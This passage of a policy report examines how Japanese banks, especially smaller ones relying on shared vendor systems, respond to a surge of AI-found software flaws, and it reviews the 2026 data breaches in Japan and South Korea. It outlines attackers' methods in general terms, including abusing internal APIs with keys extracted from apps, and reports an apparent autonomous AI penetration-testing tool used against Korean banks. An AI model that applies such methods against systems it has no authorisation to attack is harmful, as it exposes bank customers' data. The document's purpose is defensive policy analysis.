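Terai recommends stopping first and resuming once the system is safe, and this may have worked as a precaution for the institutions that had not lost data. But the stoppage followed a theft, and Hayashi's report does not connect it to measure 8 or to AI. It also affected new loans, which most people can wait a few days for, rather than cash or payments. Other cases may have gone unrecognised, because a bank that closes a service for a few hours at night can call it emergency maintenance.

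## Outsourced systems and smaller institutions

After the leak from NTT Data's loan-application system, eight financial institutions had to wait for the vendor to decide when they could take applications again. Most of Japan's smaller banks also depend on vendors for their core systems, so they can follow much of the May request only if those vendors do the work.

### Who runs the core systems

A core system is expensive to build and needs specialists day and night, so smaller banks usually share one. In its July report on IT resilience, the FSA says more than 90% of regional banks use a shared system. For example, the Bank of Yokohama and four other banks share MEJAR, which runs on NTT Data's software.

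In some groups, the banks lead the development of the system and pay a vendor to maintain and operate it, while in others they adopt a standard package developed by a vendor. *金融機関で動くシステム＆障害対応のキホン* ("The basics of financial institutions' systems and of handling failures"), from the trade publisher Kindai Sales (近代セールス社, 2022), names six suppliers of such packages: NTT Data, Hitachi, IBM Japan, Nihon Unisys, NEC and Fujitsu. All six have seats in the working group, where Nihon Unisys appears under its new name, BIPROGY. Shinkin banks also have their own joint centre.

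The vendors' market shares are harder to establish, but an FSA survey from August 2025 gives some indication of how concentrated the systems are. Vendors ran 46% of the regional banks' shared centres, a lead bank ran 31%, jointly funded bodies ran 8%, and the rest had other arrangements. These percentages suggest a total of 13 centres. If so, each serves about seven of the country's 97 regional banks on average, and a flaw in its software could expose all of the banks it serves. Shinkin banks' systems may be even more concentrated, as November's cash-machine glitch hit 128 of these banks, about half of the 254 that existed in 2024.

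Sharing a system saves money and staff, but the banks told the FSA that a failure can spread to other members, decisions take longer, and a bank's own staff gradually lose the ability to develop the system. The FSA considers the loss of skill especially serious because it also makes it harder for a bank to question a vendor's proposal or judge what a fault will affect.

### What measure 5 asks banks to check

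Under Measure 5, the bank should first confirm that its maintenance contract covers patching, says who does what, and lets the vendor work promptly at night and on holidays. If the contract covers only "maintenance" during office hours, the bank and the vendor could disagree about an urgent patch on a Saturday, when the vendor may want extra money and have no engineers on duty.

The bank must also check the vendor's service levels. The FSA defines a service level agreement (SLA) as a contract that sets out the quality of service a vendor commits to. A service level objective (SLO) is an internal target that helps an organisation keep that commitment. For example, a vendor might promise in the SLA to install critical patches within seven days and set an SLO of four days. If it takes six days, it misses the SLO but still meets the SLA. The authorities want vendors to have enough staff to meet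 both, even when many institutions need patches at once.

One bank can hardly verify alone that its vendor could patch its system in time. In a hypothetical example, a vendor's 20 engineers provide 100 working days of labour a week. The vendor maintains separate systems for 40 banks, and an urgent patch takes five working days of labour per system. Each bank asks whether the vendor can patch its system within a week, and the vendor truthfully says yes. Then a flaw turns up in a component that all 40 systems contain. Patching them all takes 200 working days of labour, or two weeks, so half the banks get their patch late because all 40 were counting on the same engineers.

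Sharing systems would reduce the patching work. If the 40 banks shared five systems, the vendor would have only five to patch. Even if each took twice as long as a separate system, the work would take 50 person-days, or half a week for the same team. However, a faulty patch would then disrupt eight banks instead of one.

The authorities expect vendors to run short of engineers. They ask banks to decide in advance how to set priorities when that happens and how to formally accept the risk of a delay. They do not say how a vendor should choose between clients. A vendor might serve its largest client first, which is unlikely to be a credit cooperative.

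The FSA has found weaknesses in how institutions check their vendors. Some sent suppliers yes-or-no questionnaires without asking for evidence, and some never inspected important suppliers. A questionnaire is weak evidence that a vendor has enough engineers, for example, because the vendor will probably answer "yes" either way. In one past incident the FSA describes, ransomware hit a company that supplied information services to regional banks, shinkin banks, insurers and others, and customers' data leaked. The company had weak login protection, and its clients' reviews of it had become a formality.

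The authorities add that contracts for shared and cloud systems must require the provider to report on its patching targets, including what they cover and whether it is meeting them. Under measure 2, users and providers should agree on their responsibilities beforehand. The shutdown plans in measure 8 must also cover these systems.

Cloud providers may be a harder case than shared centres, which know their member banks and can telephone them. A large cloud provider has too many customers for that, so it generally announces a failure to everyone at once, at a time it chooses, and covers only technical matters within its own responsibility. A small Japanese bank is unlikely to negotiate better terms. Some foreign banks address this by auditing large cloud providers jointly through an industry body, which shares the results with its members. After a failure, the FSA can also demand a report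 directly from a cloud provider that many institutions use.

### One flaw, ten banks

Suppose ten regional banks share an internet banking system run by a vendor. On a Monday, the volunteers who maintain one of the system's free software components publish a patch for a flaw that lets an outsider take over a customer's session. The timings below are invented.

| When | Step | Who decides or does the work | Who pays | Likely cause of delay |
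|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday to Tuesday | Find out whether the system contains the component | Vendor | Banks, through the regular maintenance fee | An incomplete inventory |
| Wednesday to Thursday | Judge the danger and decide how much to test | The ten banks, with the vendor's advice | Each bank, in staff time | Ten banks have to agree |
| Friday to the next Wednesday | Test the patch | Vendor tests the common program; each bank tests its own connections | Regular fee for the vendor's part; each bank for its own | The slowest bank holds up the rest |
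| Second Thursday to Friday | Approve the installation and any extra charge | Banks and vendor | Banks, by an agreed formula | The contract does not mention weekend work |
| Second Saturday night | Install the patch | Vendor | Banks, if overtime costs extra | Engineers are busy with other clients |

The customers are exposed for 12 days. An attacker with a model like Mythos Preview could have an exploit ready before the banks first discuss the problem.

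Shared systems differ most from a bank's own in the middle of the table. Banks told the FSA that agreeing on specifications and decisions takes time, and that custom processing for one member can cause faults, so each bank has to do its own testing. Centres with a lead bank seem to decide more smoothly, because it gathers the members' views and deals with the vendor for them. But 46% of centres have no lead bank. In some of those, the vendor may make the decisions in practice. This is faster, but the FSA still holds financial institutions responsible for the effect on their customers, even when a supplier is at fault.

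Some centres divide costs by each bank's deposits and volume of business, and some hire outsiders to check the bill. Other banks receive only a total from the vendor and have to ask for the details, so they may not know whether they already pay for urgent patching. Several banks have moved to another centre, but some told the FSA that undisclosed vendor specifications and the work of transferring data make moving difficult.

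The banks could greatly shorten the 12 days by settling most of this in advance. If they had authorised the vendor to install urgent patches on any night after a short common test, the work might be finished by Thursday of the first week. Such advance authorisation is the most useful thing a shared centre could adopt from measure 5, though it requires executives at all ten banks to give up a veto.

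Banks that share a system also have to decide together whether to suspend services proactively. If one bank closes its internet banking and the other nine keep theirs running, an intruder may still get into the shared program through another bank's website. Whether the intruder can then reach the first bank's customers depends on how well the vendor has separated the members' data.

### How small institutions are represented and helped

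On 24 April a reporter suggested to Katayama that regional and shinkin banks were particularly vulnerable and asked what she would do about it. She replied, in the FSA's translation, that the agency supervises all of these institutions and "must not allow any loss of confidence". She offered no specific help, though the working group had not yet met.

When the working group met, the smaller institutions took part through their associations. One represents all the shinkin banks and another represents the credit cooperatives, which numbered 143 in 2024. This is workable for shared problems but less suited to showing how one cooperative with a tiny IT department would carry out nine measures in a month.

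Financials ISAC Japan, an information sharing and analysis center, is their other link to the group. Members tell each other about attacks and defences, so a shinkin bank can learn of a new method before criminals try it there. The FSA recommends the organisation for news of attacks that flood websites with traffic and warnings about stolen logins. But a warning helps only if someone reads it and knows whether it applies, and at a bank that outsources its system, that person may work for the vendor.

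The FSA's July report describes the shortage of such people more openly than Katayama did. It says small and medium-sized institutions tend to lack both technicians and people who understand cybersecurity in governance, risk management and compliance. Even among the regional banks it asked about IT staff, 94% struggled to find or train specialists and 89% had an ageing systems department. Regional banks had hired an average of 5.4 experienced IT people each over three years, and 59 of the 98 had hired three or fewer. They were competing for the same people as the large bank whose defence team grew by about 200 over one summer.

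The FSA mainly proposes pooling the work. It suggests that cooperative institutions use the support of their central bodies, and it wants those bodies to offer more. Members of several shared centres have already set up a joint security organisation, which is exploring joint equipment purchases and exchanges staff. Some banks also share vulnerability management and a single contact point for information-sharing bodies. In its *Analytical Report on IT Resilience in the Financial Sector* (2026, English summary), the FSA promises to support such efforts with guidance, information and exercises.

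Small institutions can also benefit indirectly from the megabanks' access to Mythos, when a megabank finds a flaw in shared software and the vendor fixes it for all its customers. This doesn't help with software that the megabanks don't use, such as a core system built for regional banks. Only the vendor is likely to search such software for flaws. Hitachi is the only package supplier known to have announced that it joined Glasswing, and it has not promised to do such a search.

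### The cost, and whether it will force mergers

In July, Takaoka reported the most alarming estimate, several hundred billion yen. The article's summary presents this as a figure people mention, without naming who calculated it or how, and says the cost could speed up mergers of regional banks. The summary does not say which institutions or years the figure covers, so readers cannot work out a cost per bank, and the estimate is better treated as a sign of the industry's mood than as a forecast.

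Maintenance and shared-centre fees made up about 76% of regional banks' IT costs in a 2025 survey by the Center for Financial Industry Information Systems, which the FSA analysed. New projects for security, legal changes and disaster recovery together made up 9.1%, down from 10.2% in 2022. IT costs rose at 63% of the banks over those three years, before Mythos existed. A bank with this kind of budget has little to cut when its vendor asks for more money to patch at weekends.

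Uchino (内野, 2026) of the Daiwa Institute of Research sets out the case for mergers in *地域金融力強化プランを踏まえた地銀業界再編の方向性* ("The direction of regional bank consolidation under the plan to strengthen regional finance"). Defences against cyberattacks and money laundering cost banks of every size more each year, while shrinking local populations leave regional banks with fewer customers and deposits. Larger institutions tend to spend a smaller share of their income on running costs. Uchino doubts that most regional banks can solve these problems alone, and lists Mythos among the pressures on them.

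Mythos is only one of many pressures on regional banks. They are also losing deposits to online banks and facing competition from the megabanks' new digital services. Their number had already fallen from 132 in 1990 to 97 in 2025, according to the Daiwa Institute of Research (大和総研, 2025). If mergers continue, it will be very hard to tell which ones Mythos caused.

Uchino also doubts that size is enough. Even a bank with the ¥20 trillion in deposits that some bankers say is needed would be small beside the alliances of megabanks and mobile phone companies, and few past mergers led to lasting improvements in management. Suzuki (鈴木, 2025), also of Daiwa, found in *地方銀行の再編効果* ("The effects of regional bank consolidation") that merged banks tended to cut more staff, but warned against simply attributing the cuts to the merger.

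A merger can temporarily make the cyber problem worse. Joining two banks' systems is difficult, and the FSA lists such projects among the causes of serious outages. These projects also need many of the engineers who would otherwise be patching. Some regional banks told the FSA that they had little money for new development partly because they were still writing off the cost of past mergers.

Sharing systems more widely would bring many of the savings of a merger, and the government now subsidises both. On 24 April, the day of the coordination meeting, parliament passed a law that extends grants for merging banks to March 2031 and creates support for smaller regional institutions that share systems while staying independent. The timing shows that the policy was not a response to Mythos. Half of the regional banks in the FSA's survey were already trying to share more, including cash machines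 and loan-screening systems.

The FSA favours shared systems but warns that they could increase dependence on vendors and spread failures further. They will also take time to build, and institutions can apply for support until March 2036, which allows for years of design and development. The May request, by contrast, suggested a timeframe of about a month.

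## What has happened since May 2026

### More flaws and more patches

The surge of vulnerabilities that the May request warned of has arrived. The National Vulnerability Database, the American government's public list of software flaws, began to grow much faster in May. By the end of August it had published 57,908 flaws for the year, more than in the whole of 2025, according to Kitayama's September article. Kitayama expected the annual total to pass 100,000. At the average pace of the first eight months, the total would be about 87,000, so passing 100,000 would require roughly 10,500 a month from September, about 45% more.

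The number of patches a bank installs is a closer measure of its work. Kitayama described a large bank whose staff installed more patches over the summer than they normally do in a year. If summer means three months, they installed patches at more than four times the usual rate.

Some American banks with access to Mythos had a similar experience earlier. They had found dozens of vulnerabilities by mid-May and patched sooner than planned, according to a Reuters report summarised by the South Korean site Digital Today. They also found hundreds or thousands of flaws rated low or medium, some of which they thought could do more harm in combination. This supports the Japanese authorities' warning a week later against relying on severity scores.

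### What a higher count means

A bank that finds twice as many vulnerabilities as a year earlier may have worse software, or it may have looked harder. Seo and Park (서 and 박, 2026), in *AI 해킹 비상… 은행 4777건 취약점 드러났다* ("AI hacking emergency: 4,777 flaws come to light at banks"), report that South Korea's 20 banks ran 481 simulated attacks on themselves between 2022 and August 2026 and found 4,777 flaws, or about ten per test. In 2024 alone, they ran 107 tests and found 1,071 flaws, again about ten per test. At that rate, a bank that tests twice as often will report twice as many flaws even if its software has not changed.

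Finding more flaws makes a bank safer only if it fixes them and attackers do not improve faster. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank's software contains 500 flaws. The bank finds and fixes 50 with its old tools, and criminals know of 5. When both sides get new tools, the bank finds and fixes 100, and criminals know of 50. If each side finds flaws at random, the bank has fixed a tenth of the flaws criminals know of in the first case and a fifth in the second. That leaves criminals with an average of 4.5 usable flaws before the new tools and 40 after, almost nine times as many, even though the bank fixes twice as many flaws as before.

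We can therefore learn little about the working group from the database total or a bank's own count, because the group has no influence over how many flaws researchers publish. We can learn slightly more from the large bank's patching. The bank installed patches, as the authorities asked, and enlarged its team, as measure 4 suggests. But it might have done the same without the letter, and the number of patches installed does not show how many were still to be installed.

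It would be more useful to know how long dangerous flaws stay open. Seo and Park give partial data for South Korea, where one of the 1,071 flaws found in 2024 was still open in October 2026 because the bank would have to stop or replace the whole system to fix it. That is a very good repair rate, although Seo and Park treat it as alarming, and one flaw can be enough for an intruder. The figure does not show how long the other 1,070 flaws took to fix.

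### The autumn breaches

From September, intruders stole data from Japanese organisations of all kinds. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) put the total at about 260 million personal records in roughly half a year. That is more than twice the country's population, because many people appear in several leaks. By 12 October the ruling party was speaking of "a state of emergency in cyber space", according to *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* (Stanciuc, 2026).

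At least five financial firms disclosed leaks between August and early December, three of which came through suppliers. The largest of these involved MUFG Bank, a member of the working group. Hackers broke into KARTE, a marketing platform the bank used, and exposed about 6.5 million customer records. This account, including the bank's confirmation of the figure, comes from an investment blog post, Mark (2026), *Japan's largest bank leaks 6.5 million customer records*.

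Daiwa Securities, a large brokerage, may have lost data through a contractor that handles customers' online inquiries. News On Japan's *Daiwa Securities Says 220,000 Customer Records May Have Leaked* says that intruders had access from the night of 2 October into the next day and may have taken names and account numbers. The 220,000 records belong to about 110,000 customers. Daiwa said the information could not be used to make trades, according to Xinhua's *Japan hit by string of cyberattacks, data breaches affecting millions* (2026). In the third leak through a supplier, the Bank of Kyoto's data leaked from NTT Data's loan-application system.

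A leak at the insurer Aflac's Japanese company affected about 4.4 million people. For about 220,000 of them, the intruders got details of the bank accounts they use to pay premiums, as Mimura (三村, 2026) reported in *アフラック生命、サイバー攻撃で漏洩した口座情報を金融機関へ提供* ("Aflac gives financial institutions the account details leaked in a cyberattack"). After consulting the privacy regulator, Aflac gave the account details to the banks concerned so they could watch those accounts for fraud. This is more practical than sharing "practices", as in measure 9. The smallest case was at 01 Bank, where intruders took customer identifiers and email addresses belonging to up to 100 companies, according to Mimura's *01銀行、不正アクセスで顧客の情報漏洩* ("Customer data leaks from 01 Bank after unauthorised access").

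Fraud in brokerage accounts also jumped. The FSA counted 139 fraudulent trades in October, up from 3 in September, and put the value of the securities sold at about ¥4.8 billion, according to 日本時事新聞's *証券口座の不正取引、10月は139件* (2026) ("139 fraudulent trades in securities accounts in October"). The fraud affected ten firms. Criminals usually commit this kind of fraud by logging in as the customer, so it relates more to the FSA's 2025 request for stronger login checks than to the nine measures. It is unclear whether data from the autumn leaks helped them.

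The leaks through suppliers show a gap in the May request's coverage. Most of its measures apply to a bank's priority systems, and few banks would count a marketing platform or an inquiry desk among them. A bank could have followed the request carefully and still lost millions of records this way, so the leaks are better evidence of that gap than of whether banks complied.

None of the five leaks is known to have caused a long payment outage, the outcome Katayama feared most in April. The group deserves little credit for this, because the megabanks had kept attackers from causing such an outage before the group existed, and thieves who want data have no reason to cause one.

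### How the attackers got in

Two Japanese bodies that advise on computer security issued urgent warnings in October: the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a government agency, and JPCERT/CC, which coordinates responses to attacks. TechTargetジャパン's *金融・通信で情報漏えいが続出* (2026) ("One leak after another in finance and telecoms") summarises their findings. The attackers used several methods:

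- They scanned organisations' systems for known vulnerabilities that nobody had patched.
- They looked for badly configured servers and took settings files and backups from them.
- They sent commands to internal APIs, the interfaces through which one program asks another for data.

In the API attacks, the attacker takes apart an ordinary smartphone app to find the server's address and the key the app uses to identify itself. The attacker then sends the server commands that the app would never send, such as a request for another customer's record. This works only on badly built servers, which treat any command sent with the right key as coming from the app.

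Known but unpatched flaws therefore played a part in the wave as a whole, but no public account ties a missed patch to a particular Japanese bank or broker. The clearest case of neglect is GMO Internet, an internet company. Gehrke (2026), in *Japan FinTech Observer #188*, writes that the vulnerability behind its breach was identified in 2024 and that the company did nothing about it. By the time Gehrke wrote, GMO had asked the government to attack the hackers in return. Gehrke blames years of under-investment in Japanese IT and a lack of in-house expertise at financial institutions.

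Of the nine measures, 3 and 6 cover a bank's failure to install a published patch. But a carelessly written internal API is usually the bank's or its contractor's own code, so no software maker will send a patch for it, and someone has to look for the mistake. The request does little to make banks look, because it deals mainly with preparing for other companies' patches. Web filters, which fall under measure 7, might have caught some of these commands.

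### The evidence of AI, in Japan and South Korea

*Double Trouble* says that AI tools powered many of the Japanese attacks, but this is still an assumption for the financial firms. None of the five is publicly known to have found traces of an AI tool, and the methods that JPCERT/CC described were all in use before Mythos. The Tokyo Reporter's *Bank of Kyoto hit by massive data breach* (2026) calls that attack "sophisticated", but companies and newspapers describe most attacks that way. On 6 October, Xinhua saw no sign in the disclosures that the incidents it listed were connected.

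AI could still have been involved, since it can use old methods against far more targets than a person can. More evidence may come from the GMO case. News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Muji, Matsuya, ANA and Foreign Ministry* reports that investigators believe the hackers made a serious mistake that could help identify them.

There is firmer evidence from South Korea, where attackers took personal data from KB Kookmin, Shinhan, Hana and Busan banks. Lee (이, 2026), in *‘미토스 쇼크’가 경고한 AI 해킹 현실화* ("The AI hacking that the 'Mythos shock' warned of becomes real"), reports that the country's Financial Security Institute found that attackers had used the same internet address against all four. Web servers connected with the attacks also contained the same line of text, which named a program, ARTEX, and described it in Chinese as an "autonomous penetration-testing console". Penetration testing means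 breaking into a system to find its weaknesses, and an autonomous tool would do this with little human direction.

The text makes it likely that the attackers had such a tool, but does not show how much of the work it did. It also does not identify the attackers, since anyone can use a program written in Chinese. Lee cautions that investigators still had to establish whether AI played a part in all the incidents, and the Korean authorities were still looking into this on 14 October.

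The weaknesses at the Korean firms were ordinary. One service let people look up loan applications without proving who they were. A staff system did not check which mobile devices were connecting to it. At one firm, attackers used a known web vulnerability to install malware and then stole log files containing customer data. If an AI tool found these weaknesses, it did what a patient person could have done, but at many companies at once. This fits the concern about speed better than the concern that a model could defeat the best defences.

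The Korean attacks hit many firms but mostly took small amounts. By 3 November, 37 firms had reported 40 incidents and the loss of about 473,000 records, according to Do (도, 2026), in *37개 금융사 정보유출 47.3만건⋯금융권 580곳 보안 전수점검* ("473,000 records leaked from 37 financial firms; security checks at 580"). MUFG's leak was almost 14 times as large as that total. Some small cryptocurrency exchanges, payment firms and online lenders also lost about 1 billion won in company-managed funds.

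Comparing the two countries' figures cannot show whether Japan's working group helped, because different attackers may have hit different kinds of system, and firms in the two countries may disclose different things. South Korea had also made some preparations. Financial News' *Prepare for AI Hacking Threats* (2026) reports that the country's supervisor summoned security chiefs on 9 September to demand stronger defences. That was three weeks before the authorities confirmed the first of these breaches.

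Unlike Japan, however, South Korea has published the results of a security check on its financial firms. In early October its authorities checked 555 firms against 12 requirements, and 130 of them, nearly a quarter, fell short. The most common failings included missing patches, unsupported systems and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring, according to Do's earlier article, *금융권 해킹사고 16곳·10만건 유출⋯금융위, 보안체계 전면 재점검* ("Hacks at 16 financial firms leak 100,000 records; regulator rechecks security"). A senior official called it very painful that firms had neglected the basics after repeated inspections. That is a warning for Japan, where the nine measures also repeat much old advice.

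The Korean authorities then went further than Japan's. A firm that finds a serious vulnerability during the new round of checks must immediately stop the affected service and cut off outside access. If the service is important and the firm cannot fix the flaw quickly, it may restart the service only with other safeguards and the chief executive's approval. Japan asks banks only to prepare criteria for suspending services proactively. The Korean regulator also plans to make large firms test for flaws twice a year instead of once, and to fine firms that ignore orders to fix serious ones.

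### What the rest of the government did

The working group was part of a wider government response. On 18 May, four days after the group first met, ministries adopted a package called Project YATA-Shield for 15 sectors of critical infrastructure, including finance, telecommunications and medicine, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The name stands for "Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI" and refers to a sacred mirror in Japanese tradition that reflects things accurately.

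Under the project, the government would warn infrastructure operators and software vendors, help train specialists, work with foreign governments and large technology companies, and get technical support from the Japan AI Safety Institute. For banks, this meant help and warnings more than new duties. A health ministry summary, *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起* ("The countermeasure package and warnings to related bodies"), also lists "pioneering efforts in the financial sector" and their extension to other fields. The government was thus treating finance as a model for other sectors before anyone could know whether the approach worked.

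After the autumn breaches, the prime minister held the first meeting of a new group of cabinet ministers on 26 October, according to her office. She told them to quickly collect information from victims in the industries they oversee, not only in critical infrastructure, and pass it to the National Cybersecurity Office. The FSA will therefore probably ask banks and insurers for details sooner.

The ministers met again on 6 November and adopted the four-part emergency package. The prime minister's office published her orders from the two meetings, which roughly indicate what each part involves.

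| Part of the package | Related orders | What it could change for financial institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Basic defences, with help from AI | IPA specialists to bring forward simulated attacks that use advanced AI models | Provides a pattern for the practice attacks that the nine measures lack |
| Gathering information and investigating | Faster incident reports; more security companies in the government's information-sharing council | Earlier warnings, but less time before a firm has to report |
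| Acting against attackers | Consider every option, including entering attackers' servers to disable them | The state might stop an attack that a bank can only block |
| Helping victims and limiting harm | More advice from the police and the IPA; a way to call on private specialists from first response to recovery | Possible outside help for institutions with few experts of their own |

The cabinet had released about ¥10 billion from reserve funds that morning for the most urgent work, and the prime minister asked for more money to carry out the whole package. The ¥10 billion is for the entire country. Takaoka reported a loose estimate of several hundred billion yen for the banks' countermeasures alone, at least 20 times as much, so banks and their customers will pay for most of the patching themselves.

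The plan for faster reports could matter more to them than the money. The prime minister wants operators of essential infrastructure to report an attack to the National Cybersecurity Office within a few hours if possible, and on the same day at the latest. In the Korean case, if the first of the four banks had reported the attacking address within hours, the other three could have blocked it that night, though the attackers could then have switched to another address.

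Early reports also have drawbacks. In the first few hours, a bank rarely knows what the intruders took, and the people who could write the report are also trying to remove the intruders. A short first notice with details to follow would suit the purpose best. The same-day deadline is still a goal, and the prime minister has also asked for work on changing the law so the government can collect more information about attacks.

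None of these government measures shows whether the working group succeeded. Ministers were reacting to leaks at shops, airlines and universities as well as banks, so the emergency package does not imply that they thought the group had failed. The package could also make the group's effect harder to measure, because any improvement at the banks from November on might come from either the group or the package.

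### What became of the May request

The FSA's main follow-up was the notice of 9 October, which reminded institutions of the May request. According to Mimura's summary, it told them to check their incident response plans and the risks from outside suppliers. Both topics were relevant to that autumn's leaks. The FSA was also worried about stolen images of identity documents, such as driving licences, which may let a thief open an account online in the victim's name. It asked firms to inspect such images carefully and to start reading the document's chip instead, which cannot be copied from a photograph, without waiting for the rule that takes effect in April 2027.

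On 6 November the FSA asked customers not to click carelessly on links in emails, not to reuse passwords, to use login methods that protect against fake websites, and to call their bank about any transaction they do not recognise. It warned that leaked data could make fraudulent emails more convincing. The advice is sensible, but it deals with the aftermath of leaks and does not affect how well banks patch their systems.

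The authorities wrote in the Japanese letter of 22 May that their request was based on conditions at the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the autumn attackers often got in through suppliers and internal APIs. Yet by early December, neither a revised list nor the longer-term measures on automation had appeared in public. There was no clear sign that the group had disbanded, and TBS still introduced Terai as its chair at the end of August.

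No published survey or inspection shows how many institutions carried out the nine measures, either. The FSA could produce one, as it did after its 2025 request on the criminal use of bank accounts. South Korea checked 555 firms in only days and did not name any of the 130 offenders, so secrecy need not prevent a similar survey in Japan. A single survey would show how well Japanese institutions protect themselves now. To show what the request changed, the FSA would also need figures from before May, such as how many days each institution usually took to install an urgent patch.
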